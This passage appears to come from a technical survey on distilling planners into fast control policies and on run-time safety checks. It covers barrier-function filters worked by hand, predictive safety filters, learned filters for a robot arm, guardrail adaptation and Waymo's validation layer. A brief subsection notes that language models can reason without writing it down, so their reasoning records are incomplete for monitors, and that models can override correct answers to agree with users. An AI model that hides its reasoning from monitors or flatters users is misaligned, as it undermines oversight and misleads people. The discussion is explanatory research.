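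Given positions and speeds instead of pixels, the tree played the video game Pong as well as the network it came from. Bastani and colleagues also proved that a tree for a simplified Pong never loses, and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. These tasks have a few meaningful inputs and a few possible actions. Choosing a steering angle would be harder, since a tree can output only as many different angles as it has end points.

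A short formula can produce smooth actions. Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa trained one with three terms to calm a two-variable oscillator with position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$:

$$u=-0.9873\,x_1-2.8860\,x_2+0.2716\,x_1^2x_2$$

The first term pulls the position back to zero, the second slows the motion down, and the third weakens that braking when the oscillator is far from the center, where its own dynamics already slow it. The formula is short enough for a proof of stability by hand. Define an energy

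$$V=0.994\,x_1^2+0.5\,x_2^2$$

Substituting the formula into the oscillator's equations gives its rate of change:

$$\dot V=-1.886\,x_2^2-0.728\,x_1^2x_2^2$$

This is never positive, so the energy can't rise, and the oscillator can't stay in motion without losing some. It therefore settles at zero from any starting point. The proof ignores the limit of 5 on the size of the action, and it doesn't show that the oscillator stays within its limits before coming to rest.

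The formulas' accuracy relative to neural networks varied by task. For two connected water tanks, a six-term formula had a squared tracking error about 12 times lower than a neural network trained on the same objective. For the oscillator, the formula's error was about 20% higher than the network's. For the point that has to get around a circle, the twelve-term formula reached the target from every tested start, but its squared error there was 16 times the network's. The formulas also make the margin condition easier to apply, because a bound on how sharply the action changes with the state can be calculated from their coefficients. This bound was at most 1.7 times the largest measured value.

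All three tasks have only two state variables. The number of possible terms grows quickly with more variables, and a formula with hundreds of terms is no easier to read than a small network. Trees and formulas also need inputs that people can interpret. In LeCun's design, the policy receives learned numbers from the perception module, so a rule such as "brake if entry 212 exceeds 0.7" would be easy to read but would explain very little.

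A readable policy can still be unsafe. The distilled policy that cut through the circle in most of its runs was also a twelve-term formula. Even the version that avoided the circle has no separate term for it. Its inputs are the point's position and target, and the circle's size and location are implicit in the coefficients. If the circle moves, an engineer who understands every term must still retrain the formula.

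### Reasoning that language models don't write down

Language models that reason in writing leave a record that people and monitoring programs can read, somewhat like a planner's log. The record can be incomplete because a model can work out part of an answer inside its network without writing it down.

Unwritten reasoning in language models is only loosely parallel to distillation. An engineer who distills a planner decides when to stop computing the plan and can rerun the planner later to recover the reasons for the plan. Nobody made that decision for language models, and there is no planner to rerun, so researchers have to look inside the network with the same kinds of probes and interventions they use on chess and Sokoban agents.

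Sandmann and colleagues found an override in Leela, and they cite studies that found similar ones in language models. In those studies, a correct answer can be read from the middle layers, but later layers replace it with a wrong one because of false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user.

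## Checks kept at run time, in experiments and in deployed vehicles

A designer who can't find a safeguard within a fast policy can add a safety filter or similar check on each action the policy proposes. Safety then depends on the check rather than on how closely the policy copied its planner. The check also needs less computation than a planner, because it evaluates a proposed action instead of searching for the best plan.

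### The barrier-function filter, solved by hand

To limit how fast a robot approaches an obstacle, a barrier-function filter solves a small optimization problem at every step. For a robot that sets its velocity directly, it takes the policy's proposed velocity $k$ and looks for the closest velocity $v$ that satisfies the barrier rule:

$$\min_v\ \tfrac12\|v-k\|^2\quad\text{such that}\quad \nabla h\cdot v\;\ge\;-\alpha h$$

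Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, give the solution as a formula, so the robot needs no numerical solver. First calculate $\eta=\nabla h\cdot k+\alpha h$. If $\eta$ is zero or more, the proposal satisfies the rule and the robot carries it out. Otherwise the filter returns

$$v=k-\eta\,\frac{\nabla h}{\|\nabla h\|^2}$$

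Suppose a robot is driving past a round pillar with a radius of 1 metre. The pillar's center is at $(0,0)$ and the robot is at $(-1.2,\,0.9)$. That is 1.5 metres from the center, so the distance to the surface is $h=0.5$. The gradient $\nabla h$ is the unit vector pointing directly away from the pillar, $(-0.8,\,0.6)$. With $\alpha=1$ per second, the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s. The policy proposes 2 m/s to the right, $k=(2,0)$, which gives

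$$\eta=(-0.8)(2)+(0.6)(0)+0.5=-1.1$$

$$v=(2,0)+1.1\,(-0.8,\,0.6)=(1.12,\,0.66)$$

The filter cuts the approach speed from 1.6 to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed of 1.2 m/s unchanged. The robot slows to 1.3 m/s and turns about 30 degrees, which takes it around the pillar.

This calculation works for any policy, including one that proposes random velocities, but it needs a function $h$ for which some available action satisfies the rule in every safe state. Distance alone doesn't meet this requirement for a car. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop, so if it is 20 metres from a wall, braking can't prevent a collision even though the distance is still positive. A better $h$ is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, which is $-5$ here and would have made the filter brake earlier.

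A filter can also keep a machine safe but prevent it from finishing its task. If the robot is directly behind the pillar, at $(-1.5,\,0)$, the filter reduces the same proposal to 0.5 m/s straight ahead. The limit falls as the robot gets closer, so the robot creeps toward the pillar and never goes around it. A small sideways push would free it. Chen and colleagues warn that other combinations of policy and filter create traps that pull the machine back after a push, or make it circle forever. In simulations with linear dynamics, they removed some of these traps and kept the system safe by tuning a simple controller and its filter together. At least one unstable sticking point can remain whenever the safe region has a hole, for the same topological reason that a continuous policy can't steer a car past a post on both sides.

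### Keeping a way out

A valid barrier function can be very hard to find for a complicated machine. A predictive safety filter plans a way out instead. It accepts an action only if the machine would still have a backup plan afterwards, one that breaks no constraint and ends in a terminal set, where a simple controller can take over. For a car, the backup plan might be to brake to a stop. If $a$ is the policy's proposal, the filter solves

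$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_0-a\|^2\quad\text{such that } x_1,\dots,x_{N-1}\text{ are safe and } x_N \text{ is in the terminal set}$$

where a model of the machine predicts each state $x_t$ from the planned actions. The minimum is zero if the proposal already allows a backup plan, and the machine then carries it out unchanged.

Once the filter has found one valid plan, a valid plan will exist at every later step. After the machine takes the first action, the rest of the plan is still valid, and the simple controller can add one more action at the end. This argument assumes that the predictions are accurate and the constraints stay the same.

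Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, point out that such a filter still has to solve an optimization problem at every step, with no known limit on how long this takes. Their alternative trains a network to copy the planner's whole sequence of actions instead of only the first one. At each step, the program does the following:

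1. It simulates the network's plan once, from the current state.
2. If the plan breaks a constraint or ends outside the terminal set, the program discards it and uses the plan it stored at the previous step.
3. If the plan passes, the program uses whichever of the two plans has the lower cost.
4. The machine carries out the first action. The program stores the remaining actions and adds one from the simple controller.

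Hose and colleagues prove that if the machine starts with a safe plan, it satisfies its constraints at all times and reaches its target, however badly the network imitates the planner. This condition is easy to meet if the machine starts at rest. A poor network only makes the machine rely on stored plans more often. Hertneck and colleagues' certificate, by contrast, requires the imitation error to be small.

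They tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor and on a simulated quadcopter flying near a wall.

| System | Safe runs, network alone | Safe runs, with the check | Steps that used the stored plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 99.9% | 100% | 48.8% |
| Quadcopter | 84.8% | 100% | 8.2% |

In the reactor, the program almost always chose the stored plan because it scored better on the planning objective, not because the network's plan was unsafe. For the quadcopter, 72.5% of the rejected plans would have broken a constraint. In one run, the network's plans were safe for the first 0.6 seconds. The check then rejected three of them and the quadcopter avoided the wall, whereas without the check it crashed.

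Running the network and the check together takes 0.2 ms for the quadcopter, which is roughly 10,000 times faster than solving the planner's problem. The check takes more than two thirds of that time. It also gives every action a predicted trajectory and a cost that an engineer can read, which restores part of what distillation loses.

The proof assumes that the simulation inside the check matches the real machine exactly. It did in these tests, and Hose and colleagues leave model errors to future work. A planner's guardrails also depend on an accurate world model, so the guarantee holds when the student makes errors but can fail when the teacher's world model is wrong.

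### Does a filter make the machine worse at its task?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a machine with a perfect filter can still perform as well as the best safe policy, although engineers often assume that a filter lowers performance because it forbids some actions. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the machine in states from which it can avoid failure forever. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action.

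The proof uses two facts. A safe policy never triggers a perfect filter, so it earns the same reward with or without the filter. The filter also outputs only safe actions, whatever the policy proposes. The best total reward with the filter therefore equals the best that any safe policy can earn. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum, the filtered policy is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy. Oh and colleagues also show that learning algorithms that converge in ordinary environments still converge with the filter in place.

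The theorem requires a perfect filter to exist, every training run to start in a safe state, and the environment and rewards not to change over time. The machine must also keep using the same filter after training. The theorem does not guarantee that the policy is safe without the filter, and policies trained only with a filter have crashed in most runs once engineers removed it.

The barrier filter in the pillar example isn't perfect in this sense. It forbids an approach speed of 1.6 m/s from half a metre away, although a robot that sets its own velocity could move at that speed for a tenth of a second, cover 16 cm, and then stop. A filter that intervenes this early can reduce performance. Finding the exact set of safe states is also hard. Oh and colleagues note that the standard calculation works for at most about six continuous state variables, so they used learned approximations in their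 experiments. On one task, their simulated car still earned as much reward as cars trained without a filter, and on another it earned more.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to two opponents who both play safely, and tests the idea on four-legged robots. In the game, an attacker tries to reach a line and a defender tries to stop it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The team first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy with that filter active, and kept the filter on afterwards. They compared this method with four standard ways of training for safety, each with and without the same filter added after training.

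| Training method | Games won, no filter | Games won, filter on | Games without a violation, no filter | Games without a violation, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game ends at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| Limit on expected violations | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
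| Trained behind the filter | not applicable | 77.5% | not applicable | 87.9% |

Adding a filter only after training made three of the four policies win less often. In a second version of the game, where both robots attack, it improved safety for all four and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing actions it rejects, while a policy trained with the filter learns to avoid triggering it. So a team that plans to protect a distilled policy with a filter should probably keep the filter running during distillation.

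A real robot then played ten games against a person in each role. The policy trained behind the filter had no violation in 8 games as attacker and 9 as defender. Among the other methods, the one that did best as attacker had 6 and 8 violation-free games. Those methods played without a filter, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of training with a filter from the benefit of playing with one. Even with its filter, the robot committed violations in 3 of 20 games, which a perfect filter would have prevented.

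### Turning a network back into a planner

Distillation normally removes the planner, but it can also add one. Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026), in *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control*, start with a network that learned to drive in simulation by reinforcement learning and replace its final layer with a small MPC planner. The network outputs targets and cost weights, which the planner uses to choose the acceleration and steering. They then train this student with DAgger to reproduce the original network's actions.

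The planner has explicit constraints that the network can't change. Straight boundaries on both sides keep the car on the road, and an ellipse around each of the four nearest vehicles keeps the car away from them. The planner assumes those vehicles continue at constant speed.

The table shows collisions and departures from the road per 100 vehicles for a small and a large version of the network. CARLA and nuPlan are driving test sets whose maps the teachers had trained on. None of the policies had trained on the Waymo scenes. Student results are averages over nine training runs.

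| Policy | CARLA | nuPlan | Waymo scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 24.5 | 18.1 | 29.8 |
| Network student | 22.6 | 20.5 | 29.9 |
| Planner student, no constraints | 22.4 | 22.0 | 28.0 |
| Planner student, with constraints | 18.0 | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| Large teacher | 5.2 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| Network student | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Planner student, no constraints | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Planner student, with constraints | 5.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

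A planner without the constraints did about as well as an ordinary network, so the constraints account for most of the improvement. They helped the weaker driver more. They helped the stronger one mainly in unfamiliar scenes, where its rate of leaving the road fell from 3.5% to 2.5%. The students reached about as many of their goals as their teachers. For the large network, adding the planner took 2 to 3.3 hours on one graphics card, after the teacher had trained for 11.4 hours.

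The best version of the constrained student still failed 3.5 to 5.3 times per 100 vehicles, partly because its constraints are soft. The planner may violate one and incur a penalty proportional to the violation, since otherwise it would have no answer when a violation is unavoidable. As with the cart and its line, such a penalty works only if its weight exceeds the task's incentive to violate the constraint. Hartmann and Naghizadeh therefore make the network's cost weights add up to a fixed total. This limits the incentive, so in practice one penalty weight is high enough for every situation.

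The planner also plans only one second ahead and has no terminal set, so it can react to an obstacle too late. Braking at its limit of 4 m/s², the car needs about 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but a one-second plan covers only the first 12. A predictive safety filter would reject a plan that left too little room to stop, unless the car could steer around the obstacle. These tests also used exact map data, whereas a real car would have to detect the road edges itself.

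### When the check is a network too

The checks described so far need a formula for danger, such as the distance to a wall. Many hazards can't be expressed as a formula over camera images, so the check has to learn to recognize them. The main objection to relying on a learned check is that it is as difficult to inspect as a learned policy.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, built such a filter for a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of candy without spilling it. A world model turns the camera images into a list of learned numbers, $z$. People label recorded images as spilled or not spilled, and a network learns a margin $\ell(z)$ that is negative for spills. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then trains another network to estimate

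$$V(z)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(f(z,a))\big\}$$

where $f$ is the world model's prediction. $V(z)$ is the lowest margin the robot will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The filter samples thousands of actions and picks the one closest to the policy's proposal that doesn't lower this value too quickly.

The arm's original policy spilled the candy in 62% of 60 trials and succeeded in 38%. With the filter, it never spilled, and it succeeded in 80%. A cruder filter, which switched to a cautious backup policy whenever a proposal looked unsafe, also prevented every spill but left the arm stuck in 62% of trials. All the trials began from just three arrangements of the arm and bag, so they provide little evidence about other situations.

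Like a distilled policy, the filter was also prone to distribution shift. In earlier designs, the network that estimates $V$ trained only on the cautious backup policy's behavior, so its estimates were inaccurate for actions that the task policy proposed. In a separate test where the arm tried to lift the bag in an unsafe way, a filter trained like this allowed spills in 20% of trials. Nakamura and colleagues fixed the problem by taking half of the training data from the task policy.

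To save time, the filter replaces a slow calculation with a fast trained network. Predicting the results of 30 actions with the world model took 115 ms, and with 50 the graphics card ran out of memory. The network skips this prediction and computes the value of each action directly, which takes 10 ms for 7,600 actions. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter's learned parts rule out a formal guarantee.

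Defenders of learned filters can reply that a filter is easier to test than a policy. It only has to separate safe actions from unsafe ones, and rejecting a safe action only reduces performance somewhat, so testers can concentrate on finding unsafe actions that it accepts. The filter also doesn't depend on the task. Oh and colleagues point out that one filter can be used with any number of policies as long as the machine and the definition of failure stay the same, whereas a certificate for a policy lapses each time someone retrains the policy.

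Designers can also build a check that can't make certain errors. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, calculates the distance to each obstacle directly and has a network learn only how much to subtract for the robot's speed and direction. The network can't output a negative correction, so the result is never greater than the calculated distance. Even if the network is wrong, the check can't classify a position inside a detected obstacle as safe. But the network may subtract too little for a fast robot, and the guarantee doesn't cover obstacles that the sensors miss.

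Simulation can also limit the damage from learned errors. Oh and colleagues trained a backup policy and a network that estimates safety, then built two filters from them. The first filter relied on the network's estimate and allowed some violations during training. The second simulated the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and accepted the action only if the car came safely to a stop. This second filter allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. A poor backup policy only makes the filter more cautious, because the simulation catches the policy's mistakes. However, the method needs an accurate simulator, which the arm with the candy didn't have.

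The reply is therefore strongest for checks whose final test is an explicit calculation. When the whole check is learned from images, testing it may be no easier than testing a policy. It has to be right in every state that any policy might reach, and it often uses the same cameras as the policy it checks.

### Changing a guardrail after training

An explicit filter, like a planner, can apply a changed guardrail at its next step, but the change isn't safe at every moment. If engineers move the cart's line from 1 metre to 80 cm, a cart already at 90 cm has crossed the new line, and a stored backup plan that ends at 1 metre is no longer valid. Engineers should therefore apply the change while the machine is stopped or well away from the limit. A learned filter takes longer to update, because if the definition of a spill changes, people have to relabel images and retrain the filter.

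Retraining a distilled policy for each change takes a lot of computation. In *Fine-Tuning of Neural Network Approximate MPC without Retraining via Bayesian Optimization*, Hose, Brunzema and colleagues (2025) say that producing one dataset can take up to tens of thousands of processor-core hours, and suggest that this is one reason engineers rarely use distilled planners on fast robots.

Hose, Gräfe and Trimpe (2024), in *Parameter-Adaptive Approximate MPC*, found a way to avoid retraining for small changes. Let $\theta$ stand for the planner's settings, such as a mass, a cost weight or the position of a limit. One network copies the planner's action under the original settings $\theta_0$. A second network copies the sensitivity, which is how much the planner's action would change per unit change in each setting. The machine then acts on

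$$u=\hat\pi(x)+\hat S(x)\,(\theta-\theta_0)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the first network and $\hat S$ the second. Suppose the cart can move at most 1 metre per step, its goal is beyond the line, and the line $\theta$ is at 1 metre. From 0.5 metres, the planner moves the cart 0.5 metres, up to the line. Each centimetre by which the line moves changes this action by a centimetre, so the sensitivity is 1. When the line moves to 0.8 metres, the formula gives $0.5+1\times(-0.2)=0.3$, and the cart stops at the new line.

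If the cart starts at $-0.1$ metres instead, the old line is 1.1 metres away. The planner moves the cart 1 metre, which is the motor's limit, so the action's sensitivity to the line's position is 0. With the line at 0.8 metres, the cart should move 0.9 metres, but the formula still gives 1 metre and the cart ends up 0.1 metres past the line. The correction fails because the plan is now limited by the line instead of the motor.

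Hose and colleagues assume in their stability proof that this doesn't happen. Under that assumption, the extra error grows at most in proportion to the change in settings, and the system stays stable as long as the total error is within what the planner can tolerate. They found that the method can still work for small changes when the assumption is ignored. But a new guardrail often matters because it limits plans that the old ones allowed.

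Their experiments changed the machine rather than its safeguards. The task was to swing a pendulum upright on a moving cart, and the settings were masses, friction and motor constants. With corrected settings, the same pair of networks worked on two real machines with different properties, while the uncorrected policy failed on both. The original dataset of 368,000 planner solutions took more than 12,000 core hours to compute. Finding good settings took minutes, while generating new datasets would have taken weeks. The 2025 study by Hose and colleagues automated the search for settings and needed only about 20 trials on the real machine.

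The method therefore lets engineers make small adjustments to guardrails they thought of before training. It can't add a guardrail that has no setting in the original planner, such as one for a newly closed part of a factory floor. An explicit filter can add one if someone can write the new constraint as a function of the state.

### What Waymo runs beside its learned driver

Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes how the company, which operates driverless taxis, trains large teacher models to drive safely and comfortably, then distills them into smaller students that run in the car. A separate onboard validation layer verifies the trajectories that the student produces. The result resembles LeCun's Mode-1 with a filter added, though the distillation isn't his compiling step because the teachers are themselves learned models.

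In August 2026, Waymo (2026) called the validation layer "non-negotiable" for expanding a service without human drivers. It argued that a single network that turns camera pixels directly into steering commands can fail in ways nobody can trace. The company describes the layer as an "independent", "AI-based" system that monitors every trajectory the driving system proposes. If a network decides whether to accept a trajectory, the objection to learned filters applies too. The layer's independence matters at least as much, because a check that shares the driving system's sensors or training data could miss the same pedestrian.

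These are a company's statements about its own product, and they also help set it apart from competitors. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that rivals' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems creates risks. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reported that the company published its 2025 description after its cars killed pets in several incidents, and it presented the disclosure as an attempt to build trust.

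This reporting isn't outside evidence that the validation layer works. Waymo has driven 200 million driverless miles, according to Axios, but crash statistics from those miles measure the driver and the layer together. To isolate the layer's effect, an outside evaluator would need to know how often it rejects a trajectory, how many of the rejected trajectories would have led to a crash, and how many dangerous ones it lets through. Waymo could measure much of this in simulation by running the same scenes with and without the layer, as researchers have done with filters for robots.
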